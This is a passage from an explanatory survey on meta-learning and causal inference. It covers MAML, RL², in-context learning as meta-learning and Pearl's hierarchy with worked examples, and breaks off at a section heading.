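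Hyperparameter search has an outer loop, in which developers try several values of a setting, such as how far each training step moves the weights, and keep the best one. Doing this for one task improves only the solution to that task. The search becomes meta-learning when developers choose the setting for its results across many tasks and then use it on new ones. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, considers this one of the most straightforward kinds of meta-learning.

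The idea of meta-learning began in psychology. In the 1940s, Harry Harlow ran experiments on what he called learning sets. Monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always hid a reward, and a new pair replaced the old one every six trials. The best strategy is to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it hid the reward and switch if it didn't. Wang recounts that the monkeys found this strategy only after a great many pairs. Knowing which object had hidden the reward didn't help with the next pair, so they could carry over only the strategy.

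An early source in computer science is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis, which proposed evolving programs that learn, then evolving the methods that evolve them, and so on. Wang describes similar nested learning in nature. Evolution supplies general expectations about the world, a lifetime of experience adds knowledge of particular kinds of task, and both speed up learning a new video game or finding a restaurant in an unfamiliar city.

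### MAML, step by step

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known modern method, MAML, which changes only the starting weights. MAML uses gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The gradient of the error (or "loss") gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights a small distance the other way.

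MAML starts from random weights θ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several tasks at random.
2. For each task *i*, take one gradient step from θ, using a few examples. This gives adapted weights θ′<sub>*i*</sub> = θ − α∇*L*<sub>*i*</sub>(θ), where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the task's loss and α is the size of the inner step.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted copy on fresh examples of its own task.
4. Change the shared starting point so that these later losses go down: θ ← θ − β∇<sub>θ</sub> Σ*L*<sub>*i*</sub>(θ′<sub>*i*</sub>), where β is the size of the outer step.

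Step 2 is the inner loop, step 3 tests its result, and step 4 is the outer loop. The program then discards the adapted copies and keeps only θ. For a new task, the network starts from θ and takes one or more ordinary gradient steps.

For example, a model with a single weight θ might have two tasks. Task A has the loss θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task B has the loss 4(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. The inner step size is 0.1.

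Joint training on both tasks minimises θ² + 4(θ − 10)², which gives θ = 8. MAML instead minimises the total loss after one gradient step on each task. For task A, the step moves θ to θ − 0.1 × 2θ = 0.8θ, a fifth of the distance to the solution. For task B, the gradient is 8(θ − 10), and the step covers four fifths of the distance. The total loss is then 0.64θ² + 0.16(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 2.

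| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Task A after the step | Task B after the step | Total after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, θ = 8 | 80 | 40.96 | 0.64 | 41.6 |
| MAML, θ = 2 | 260 | 2.56 | 10.24 | 12.8 |

MAML's starting point is more than three times worse than joint training's before any learning, but more than three times better afterwards. Joint training stays close to task B's solution because task B's loss is steeper, so errors on it add more to the total. That steepness also makes task B quick to learn, so starting far from its solution does little harm. Task A is slow to learn, so the starting point has to be near its solution. With an inner step of 0.125, a single step would solve task B from anywhere, and MAML would start exactly at task A's solution, 0.

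Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, worked this out for linear regression in general. Joint training gives more weight to the tasks that gradient descent learns quickly, while MAML gives more weight to the slow ones. They found that MAML has a large advantage only when some tasks are much slower to learn than others and the slow tasks have similar solutions, far from those of the fast ones. If tasks A and B had been equally steep, both methods would have given θ = 5.

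Step 4 takes a lot of computation. To find out how a change in θ affects the loss after the inner step, the program has to calculate how the gradient itself changes, which requires second derivatives. *Sharp-MAML* (2022) adds that the resulting loss has more local minima, low points where gradient descent can get stuck. Finn and colleagues tried leaving out the second derivatives. In the example above, this shortcut would settle at θ = 5, with a total loss of 20 after the step. On their photographs, it made almost no difference to the results and sped up the network's computations by about a third.

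MAML's clearest demonstration used sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the whole curve from a few points on it. After MAML training, it could do this from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it predicted the other half roughly correctly, because it had learned that these curves repeat. A network trained on all the waves together couldn't adapt from so few points, because different waves have different outputs for the same input.

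On MiniImagenet, a set of small photographs, MAML classified 48.7% of images correctly when given one labeled example of each of five classes (a 5-way 1-shot test). Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning reached 28.9%, and matching each image to its nearest example reached 41.1%. With five examples per class, accuracy was 63.1% for MAML, 49.8% for fine-tuning and 51.0% for nearest-example matching.

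These scores don't show that the network had become a better learner in any deep sense. According to Collins and colleagues, several later studies got equally good few-shot results when only some of the weights adapted, or when training had no inner loop. In image recognition, much of the benefit may come from a good general representation of images, which ordinary pretraining can also provide.

### Learning without changing the weights

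In MAML, a person chose gradient descent as the inner loop's learning method. The outer loop can also produce the learning method itself. *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

Their agent is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, its activations, from one moment to the next. Its inputs are its observations, its last action and the resulting reward. During training, the agent faces each problem for several rounds and keeps its activations between rounds, but they return to their starting values when a new problem begins. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the rounds of a problem. To do well, the agent has to identify the problem early,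 so training favours weights that make the activations work as a fast learner. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody has to program the balance between exploring and using what is known, because it follows from rewarding the total.

One test used slot machines, each with its own fixed, unknown chance of paying out. The table compares the agent's average number of payouts with that of the Gittins index, a method from mathematical statistics that is optimal for a closely related problem.

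| Pulls | Machines | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The agent did about as well as the Gittins index on short problems but did worse on the longest and largest one, apparently because of the outer loop. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it performed as well as the index, so the network could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

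*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) explains why this kind of training tends towards Bayesian inference, the method behind the model of the number game. Suppose a network has to predict coin flips. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, and all biases are equally likely. Among sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, the next flip is heads 3/5 of the time, because coins that favour heads produce this beginning more often. The network never learns which coin it has, so the best it can do after this beginning is predict heads with probability 3/5, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the predicted probability of heads is (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2).

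So the network can arrive at the Bayesian answer by reducing its prediction errors, without being given the rule. It needs to store only the counts of heads and tails, so heads–tails should leave it in the same state as tails–heads. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small network and plotted its internal states, the states nearly formed the grid of counts that the theory predicts. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared trained agents with exact Bayesian ones on prediction and slot-machine problems. The two kinds of agent behaved alike, and their internal states corresponded closely enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

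The argument assumes that training finds the best possible solution, but the 50-machine result shows that it may not. Even when it does, the network is Bayesian only about the tasks it trained on. If every training coin favours heads, the network will predict heads and will recognise a coin that favours tails slowly, if at all.

### In-context learning as unplanned meta-learning

Ortega and colleagues showed that meta-learning can arise without anyone dividing the data into tasks, when a network with limited memory predicts a single long stream of data. The network repeatedly returns to the same memory state while the hidden situation behind the data differs, and each return works like the start of a new task. They warned that developers cannot easily control what such a network learns to learn.

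The first lines of a document indicate its language, subject and format, and a model that uses them will predict the rest better. If a page lists three French words with their English translations and then a fourth French word, the model has to work out the pattern to predict what follows. Pretraining then acts as the outer loop of meta-learning, and reading the prompt acts as the inner loop. In-context learning probably arises this way in language models, although their training data are too large and messy for anyone to trace it directly.

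Researchers have therefore studied small models. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only on numbers. Each prompt had its own hidden rule, a list of 20 weights, and contained example inputs of 20 numbers with their weighted sums. The transformer had to predict the sum for a new input. Least squares, the standard statistical method, finds the rule exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

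The transformer must have computed the answer from the examples rather than looking up the closest rule from training. It had seen 32 million rules, but the best match among them would still leave an error of about 0.2, higher than the transformer's own. A version trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well, although its best match would leave an error of 0.5. The experiment shows that training can produce a learning method that nobody programmed. Because Garg and colleagues chose the tasks, it doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces the same method.

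### What happens inside the network

According to one account, the transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size η on *N* examples (*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>). Its prediction for a new input *x* is then

(η/*N*) Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x*)

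The product *x*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* measures how well an earlier input matches the new one, so the prediction is a sum of the earlier answers weighted by this match. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, similarly compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up information from them according to how well they match.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of simplified attention can carry out exactly one such step. They then trained a network with one such layer on regression problems, and its predictions were nearly identical to those of a gradient step. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the shape of the error curve. The proof leaves out the softmax, a part of ordinary attention that turns the matches into proportions.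 Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Gradient descent may be one of several methods that transformers use. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that transformers used different regression methods depending on their size and the noise in the data.

The main objection is that real language models don't train on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that their equivalence is still an open hypothesis. The mathematics shows that a transformer could learn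 by gradient descent inside its layers, but the best evidence from a real language model is against the simple claim that in-context learning is gradient descent.

### How many training tasks it takes

If a network trains on very few tasks, it can memorise them and never learn how to learn. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks are needed to change this. They used the same kind of problem as Garg and colleagues, with 8 weights per rule and up to 16 noisy examples. They trained each transformer on a fixed list of rules and varied the length of the list from one transformer to the next. They then compared the transformers with two ideal predictors, one that assumed the hidden rule was on the training list and one (ridge regression) that allowed any rule.

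With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing excellently on those rules and poorly on new ones. As the number of training rules grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and the decisive change came somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. With fewer rules than this, more training on the same rules made the transformer rely more on them, but with more rules, it improved performance on new ones.

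This bears on the argument that a learner can never learn a task to which it gives zero probability. A strict Bayesian working from the training list gives every unlisted rule zero probability. The transformer could handle new rules because it was an imperfect Bayesian, at the expense of scoring slightly below the best possible on the training rules. Presumably a general method was easier to find or store than tens of thousands of separate rules. Consistent with this explanation, larger networks needed a longer list before they generalised, and a penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising, made a considerably shorter list sufficient. But every new rule was still a weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't show that the transformer could learn a different kind of task.

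Researchers still dispute whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference, or even learning. *Learning without training* (2025) describes one position, that the examples only help the model settle on something it already knows. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large language models, treating a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept. Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in their title, but their claim is narrower than that and does not flatly contradict *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025). Ridge regression is itself Bayesian inference, with a prior that covers all possible rules, so they showed only that the transformer's prior was wider than its list of training tasks.

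### Lake and Baroni's invented language

By 2023, researchers were using meta-learning to answer old doubts about neural networks. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that such networks lack systematicity, the ability to recombine what they know. A child who knows "skip", for example, also understands "skip backwards" and "skip twice".

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested this with a made-up language in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as repeating. Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions with their results and then had to carry out 10 new ones. They gave exactly the right sequence of circles 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

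The network was a standard transformer. Each training task used a small language with its own randomly generated grammar, and the network had to interpret new instructions using the study examples in its input. Its weights stayed fixed during the test. With its answers sampled at random to imitate people, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on the longer answers. When it always gave its most probable answer, the network from the best of ten training runs got everything right.

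The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human errors in its training, at roughly the rates they had observed. Even so, one common human error, translating each word into a single circle, made up 56.3% of the network's mistakes but only 24.4% of people's.

The accuracy is more informative because it shows that a standard network needed no special machinery for rules once its training rewarded combining known parts in new ways. On SCAN and COGS, two existing tests of the same ability, the method brought error rates below 1% on the parts that use known words in new combinations, though those parts don't test new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni say the method models adult skill, not how children acquire it. Unlike a child, the network practised on a long series of miniature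 languages built for the purpose.

### AdA, and language agents since 2025

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the RL² method on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes their agent, AdA, which acts in a simulated 3D world and sees it through a first-person camera. Objects obey rules that differ from task to task, and the agent often has to discover these rules by experiment. For instance, a purple cube might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come close together. The world allows more than 10<sup>40</sup> tasks.

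During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA's memory was cleared only between tasks. A separate program chose tasks at the edge of what AdA could do, because most random tasks were much too easy or much too hard. The memory was a transformer, because a plain recurrent network like the one in RL² failed to adapt in this world.

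In tests, AdA had fixed weights and faced new tasks that people had written. It tried things out, found a solution within a few attempts and then improved on it, about as fast as human players who had practised in the same world. This comparison doesn't count the outer loop of training, where AdA took four billion steps in the first phase alone while also learning from an earlier agent. If each step is one observation, that is about 17 years of play at normal speed. All the test tasks also took place in the world where AdA had trained.

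More recent work deliberately gives language models an outer loop of this kind. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, which trains a language agent on a series of attempts at the same task. The agent writes a reflection on its attempts and reads it before trying again, so its inner loop works through text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt earns no reward, even if it reveals how to succeed next time. LaMer also credits an early attempt with rewards from later ones, so the agent can gain reward by exploring first.

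*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar scheme for games against other players. An agent plays the same opponent several times, keeps notes on it, and earns its training reward from the final game. It trains against varied opponents so that it learns how to find counter-strategies instead of learning only one.

### Measuring whether a system has learned to learn

Researchers usually measure meta-learning with a learning curve on tasks that were not part of training. The curve plots the average score after zero, one, two or more examples, or after successive attempts. A steep curve shows that the system learns fast, but not why. To attribute the speed to meta-learning, a tester needs a second curve from a similar system without the outer loop. Finn and colleagues made this comparison between MAML and a network trained on the same sine waves in the ordinary way. A more direct test would plot how the curves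 improve as the number of training tasks grows.

Deciding how much the test tasks should differ from the training tasks is harder. Finn and colleagues divided Omniglot by character regardless of alphabet, so closely related characters could appear in both training and testing. Two well-known benchmarks from 2019 are more demanding. Meta-Dataset, by Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues, combines ten image datasets and reserves two of them, traffic signs and everyday scenes, entirely for testing. It also varies the number of classes and examples. Meta-World, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. In its largest meta-learning test, an agent trains on 45 tasks and then has to learn the other five. Yu and colleagues found that the methods of the time struggled even with ten training tasks.

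The tasks in these tests still resemble the training tasks. A new Meta-World task uses the same arm on the same table, and every new rule in the regression experiments was a weighted sum. Ortega and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no adequate formal way to describe the structure of tasks or to measure how similar two classes of task are. Without one, "held-out" can mean anything from a new slope to a new kind of problem. Garg and colleagues sensibly moved away from the training conditions by degrees. Their transformer performed well when they doubled the size of the test input and got gradually worse beyond that. Such a curve is more useful than a single score, but nobody can draw one for a large language model without knowing what the model was trained on.

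### Learning fast and keeping nothing

AdA can work out a task in a few minutes, but it then loses its memory of the task, just as a language model loses what it learned from a prompt. This leaves open whether such a system has learned to learn.

A model that forgets what it learned in each session can still meet the criterion for meta-learning, because the outer loop produced a way of learning that is stored in the weights and outlasts every session. Only the results of the inner loop disappear. A monkey in Harlow's experiment that forgot every pair of objects but kept the strategy would also have met the criterion.

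However, the outer loop of meta-learning stopped when training ended, so a model with fixed weights and no saved notes doesn't get better at learning. If it meets ten unfamiliar gadgets in ten separate sessions, the tenth will take it as long as the first, apart from luck and differences between the gadgets, whereas a person would speed up. A tester can detect this only with a series of related tasks, and has to state whether the system may keep its memory from one task to the next. As a related measure for continual learning, Ortega and colleagues suggested timing how quickly a system recovers an old skill instead of checking whether it can still perform it immediately.

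### AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems

Developers now also use AI systems to help train other AI systems. An AI agent might, for example, propose a change to the training procedure, train a small model with it, measure the result and try again.

Training a model can be seen as an inner loop, and the research that changes the training as an outer loop. This structure is closer to Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal than MAML is, because the outer loop can change any part of the procedure, not just the starting weights as in MAML. If the learner is the whole laboratory, including its people, models and computers, then a laboratory that produces each improvement faster than the last is learning to learn.

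A model that does AI research doesn't necessarily have the ability to meta-learn. The model that benefits from the research is usually a different one, and the researcher's own weights don't change as a result of its discoveries. Faster progress in AI wouldn't show that a model can meta-learn either, because people measure that progress per month or per year, whereas meta-learning concerns progress per example or per attempt. Models could improve faster from year to year because of more experiments and better data, and still need just as many examples to learn something new.

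The case would be stronger if a training method found by an AI system also worked on tasks and models that weren't used to find it, which is the held-out test again. It would also be stronger if models trained with this method learned new tasks from less data than their predecessors. Without the second finding, a useful new method would be evidence that AI can do research, but only weak evidence that any one system is getting better at learning.

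## Causal inference: association, intervention and counterfactual

A system can learn quickly from examples, and get quicker with practice, while learning only which things tend to occur together. These associations are enough to predict events that nobody interferes with, but often not to choose an action, because the action can disrupt the pattern behind the prediction. Wang, Richardson and Robins point out in *Causal Inference* (2025) that determining the consequences of interventions requires assumptions beyond those of purely statistical analysis.

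### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. In his notation, capital letters stand for variables and small letters for their values.

| Level | Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y ∣ x) | How likely y is among cases where X happens to be x | Is a customer who buys toothpaste more likely to buy floss? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y ∣ do(x)) | How likely y is if somebody sets X to x | What happens to sales if we double the price? |
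| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(y<sub>x</sub> ∣ x′, y′) | How likely it is that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′ | Joe left college after two years. What would he earn if he had finished? |

Pearl uses the example of a shop doubling a price to explain why past records may not be enough to predict the effect of an action. The shop may have charged double before, but perhaps only during a shortage, when customers had little choice. If it doubled the price on an ordinary day, customers might leave without buying.

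*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with two dice to show how much seeing and doing can differ. An observer learns only the sum of the dice, X, and the difference between them, Y. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one and the difference must be 0, so P(Y=0 ∣ X=2) = 1. Now suppose somebody writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show. This doesn't affect the dice, which still match one time in six, so P(Y=0 ∣ do(X=2)) = 1/6.

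### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model describes how each variable gets its value. It has four parts:

- background variables, U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model explains, V;
- an equation for each variable in V, which computes its value from background variables and other variables in V;
- the probabilities of the background variables.

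In the dice game, the background variables are the two dice, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, and each face has a probability of 1/6. The equations are X = U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> and Y = U<sub>1</sub> − U<sub>2</sub>.

Structural equations have a direction, unlike those of ordinary algebra. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease of severity x that produces a symptom of severity y = βx + u, where u covers everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra allows us to rewrite this as x = (y − u)/β, but that doesn't mean relieving the symptom would cure the disease. To work out the effect of do(X = x), an analyst replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the symptom in this way replaces only the symptom's equation, so the severity of the disease doesn't change.

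A causal graph is a simpler picture of the same model. It has a point for each variable in V and an arrow from A to B if A appears in B's equation. The graph shows which variables directly affect which, but not how strongly or in what way. Its main assumptions are the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out any direct influence, while an arrow allows for one that may be tiny. A dashed arrow with two heads marks a hidden common cause, such as the dice that determine both the sum and the difference.

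### The kidney-stone data

A 1986 study of London hospitals compared treatments for kidney stones. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) helped make it a standard example in statistics. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was keyhole surgery, which removes the stone through a small cut. The figures below, from the 1994 paper, show the successes in each group.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
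|---|---|---|---|
| A (open surgery) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B (keyhole) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but a lower success rate overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors tried to avoid open surgery, which had a greater risk of complications, unless the stone was very large. About 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients, and large stones are harder to treat. Stone size was a confounder because it affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of success.

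To compare the treatments fairly, we can ask how many patients would have recovered if all 700 had received the same one. Of these patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. We apply each treatment's success rates to this common mixture:

P(success ∣ do(A)) = 0.51 × 81/87 + 0.49 × 192/263 ≈ 83%

P(success ∣ do(B)) = 0.51 × 234/270 + 0.49 × 55/80 ≈ 78%

The order is now reversed. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the same weighting and also favours open surgery. The original 83% for keyhole surgery correctly described what had happened, but it depended on the doctors' habit of choosing that operation for easy cases, so it would have been a poor guide to what would happen if they changed that habit.

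The general version of this calculation is the back-door formula:

P(y ∣ do(x)) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(y ∣ x, s) P(s)

S is the variable or set of variables that the analyst adjusts for. A back-door path is a route from X to Y in the graph that starts with an arrow pointing into X. In the example, it runs from treatment to stone size to success. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the formula is correct if S blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X affects. Comparing patients with stones of the same size blocks the path in the example, because size can no longer make the groups differ.

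The calculation thus assumes that every common cause of treatment and success has been accounted for. Experienced surgeons, for example, might have been both more likely to choose open surgery and better at it. *Confounding* raises this possibility and notes that we cannot know whether taking it into account would reverse the result again. The numbers in the table cannot settle the matter because, as Pearl points out, a graph with arrows between all three variables fits any data on them.

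Adjusting for every available variable can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that the two columns recorded whether patients had a fever after the operation, with "no fever" in place of "small stones". If the operation causes the fever, and nothing confounds the comparison, the overall figures are right and keyhole surgery is better. Adjusting for fever would hide one of the benefits of keyhole surgery, that fewer patients get a fever. The data from the same 700 patients would then support the opposite advice, because the causal graph is different.

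Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can create an association between them. Two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one came up tails, heads on one coin means tails on the other.

### A counterfactual in three steps

Suppose a plant's growth in centimetres is Y = 2X + U, where X is the number of spoonfuls of fertiliser and U covers everything else, such as soil and light. One plant received one spoonful and grew 5 centimetres. How much would it have grown without fertiliser?

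1. Abduction means using what happened to work out the background conditions. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, this plant had U = 3.
2. Action means changing the model to fit the "what if". We set X to 0 and leave the equation for Y alone.
3. Prediction means calculating the outcome with the same background conditions, which gives Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The plant would have grown 3 centimetres. If U averages 1 across all plants, then plants without fertiliser grow 1 centimetre on average, which is the answer to the interventional question. The answer for this plant is higher because its actual growth showed that it had good conditions.

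In other models, the evidence may fit several background conditions, and the answer is then a probability. Bareinboim and colleagues invented a drug that helps people with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be resistant. The three levels give very different impressions of this drug:

- Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not.
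- If everybody took it, 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody did.
- Of the patients who went without it and died, only about 2% would have survived with it.

The doctors gave the drug mainly to patients it would help. The survival figures therefore make the drug look excellent (association), but giving it to everyone would be a disaster (intervention), and hardly any of the people who died without it would have benefited from it (counterfactual).

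Even a perfect experiment may not answer a counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two possible worlds in which half of all patients survive whether or not they are treated. In the first world, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it saves the half who would have died without it and kills the half who would have lived. A trial would find 50% survival in both groups in either world, and it could not distinguish the worlds because it cannot observe the same patient both with and without treatment. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world and would have lived without it in the second.

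### Why data often cannot settle the graph

In the kidney-stone example, nobody needs data to know that surgery doesn't change how large the stone was beforehand. In other cases, the direction of the arrows is the main question. The probability of seeing x and y together can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y ∣ x) = P(y) P(x ∣ y)

A model in which X causes Y can use the first form, and a model in which Y causes X can use the second, so both can fit any data on the two variables perfectly. This is why the woman with the kitchen gadget could watch the lamp and the hot water all day without learning which caused the other.

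Observing a third variable doesn't necessarily reveal the direction of causation. Suppose that X is a coin toss (0 or 1), Z copies X with a 10% chance of error, and Y copies Z with the same chance of error. If the chain instead runs from Y to Z to X, all the frequencies are the same. But if somebody sets X to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) in the chain that starts with X. In the reversed chain, setting X doesn't affect Y, which still equals 1 in 50% of cases.

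Some causal graphs produce a distinctive pattern in the data. If X and Y are independent causes of Z, they are unrelated overall but usually become related when we look only at cases with the same value of Z. In a chain, where X causes Z and Z causes Y, X and Y are usually related overall but become unrelated among cases with the same value of Z. Causal discovery methods search for such differences and can often recover part of the graph. But they rely on assumptions, for example that no two influences cancel out exactly and make causally connected variables appear unrelated.

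Experiments give much stronger evidence. If a coin toss decides who gets which treatment, the choice cannot be influenced by stone size, the surgeon's experience or any cause that nobody has thought of. In the graph, randomisation removes every arrow into the treatment except the one from the coin. *Confounding* points out that doctors would have to stop choosing the treatment they believed was best for each patient. An experiment also gives direct evidence only about the actions tried, and usually only about their average effect.

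### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the level above. For any model, some other model gives the same observations but differs on the effects of some intervention. For almost any model, some other model also gives the same results in every possible experiment but differs on some counterfactual.

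Here, "almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist, for example when Y always copies X, because experiments then settle every counterfactual. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which means a set that is negligibly small under a different notion of size.

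The theorem still allows causal inference from observations, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but the observations must be combined with assumptions. If the graph is known and has no hidden confounders, observations are enough to calculate the effect of every intervention. With hidden confounders, this is sometimes still possible, and in other cases an analyst can at least calculate a range that must contain the effect.

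The theorem is about what can be inferred from a given kind of information, so it applies to human statisticians as much as to neural networks. More data of the same kind or a larger computer would not remove the limit.

A learner with a good prior can guess the right causal graph from data that don't determine it, as in the number game. But Pearl notes that causal assumptions differ from ordinary statistical priors, whose influence tends to fade as data accumulate. A wrong causal assumption can do as much damage with a million patients as with 700.

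### Three abilities with one name

When people name causal inference as a criterion for AGI, they may have any of three abilities in mind.

One task is to estimate an effect when the graph is given, as in the kidney-stone calculation. Computers have long been able to do much of this. Pearl's 2018 paper describes algorithms that need no knowledge of the subject beyond the graph. They take a graph and a question, work out whether the question can be answered from the available kind of data, and produce the formula if it can.

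Another ability is discovering the causal graph from data, experiments or background knowledge. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) treats this as a separate "Rung 0" below Pearl's three levels, because reasoning at those levels usually starts from some causal structure. Much of science consists of this kind of discovery, and it is hard despite the label, because the data often don't determine the graph.

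The third is everyday causal judgement, such as whether the aspirin cured a headache or whose mistake caused an accident. People make such judgements constantly without drawing graphs. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action, which is a counterfactual question. A known difficulty with this test arises when two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. The prisoner would have died without the first soldier's shot, and also without the second's, so the test implies that neither soldier caused the death, which few people would accept.

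Success at association, intervention or counterfactual reasoning doesn't guarantee success at the others. A statistics program can calculate adjusted survival rates without being able to explain why a lamp has gone out, while most people can explain the lamp but can't calculate the rates. A claim that a machine can or cannot "do causal inference" therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the information available.

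### How people learn causes

Children seem to learn about causes partly by experimenting. Bareinboim and colleagues summarise research in which young children ask "what if" and "why", form causal hypotheses from data and test them by acting on the world.

Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed preschool children a box that lit up and played music when an experimenter put certain blocks on it. One block set off the box by itself, while a second worked only when the first was there too. The children mostly picked the first block as the cause, although both had been on the box when it lit up. They took into account what happened when the other block was absent, much as we did with stone size.

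Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz gave preschoolers a toy with two levers that made two figures pop up. Some children had seen an adult press both levers together, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. These children tended to keep playing with the toy even when they could have had a new one. Children who had seen the levers work separately preferred the new toy. Confounded evidence apparently made the toy more interesting, and further play could resolve the ambiguity.

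Christopher Lucas and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds were quicker than adults to learn that a machine needed two blocks at once, apparently because the adults expected single causes. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that adults were fairly poor at working out causal networks by watching, but improved when they could intervene.

People also see causes that aren't there. In experiments by Helena Matute and others, participants could give a useless medicine to imaginary patients, most of whom recovered. Participants who often gave the medicine tended to conclude that it worked. They had seen many recoveries after treatment and few untreated patients. This is an error at the lowest of Pearl's levels, because comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients would have exposed it.

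These were mostly small tasks with toys, blocks or invented patients, so they don't establish how well people reason about causes in general. But they suggest what "human-level" should mean here. Ordinary adults use interventions and background knowledge well, but make predictable mistakes when they only watch. A machine that made no such mistakes would exceed the human standard.

### Pearl's argument and the replies to it

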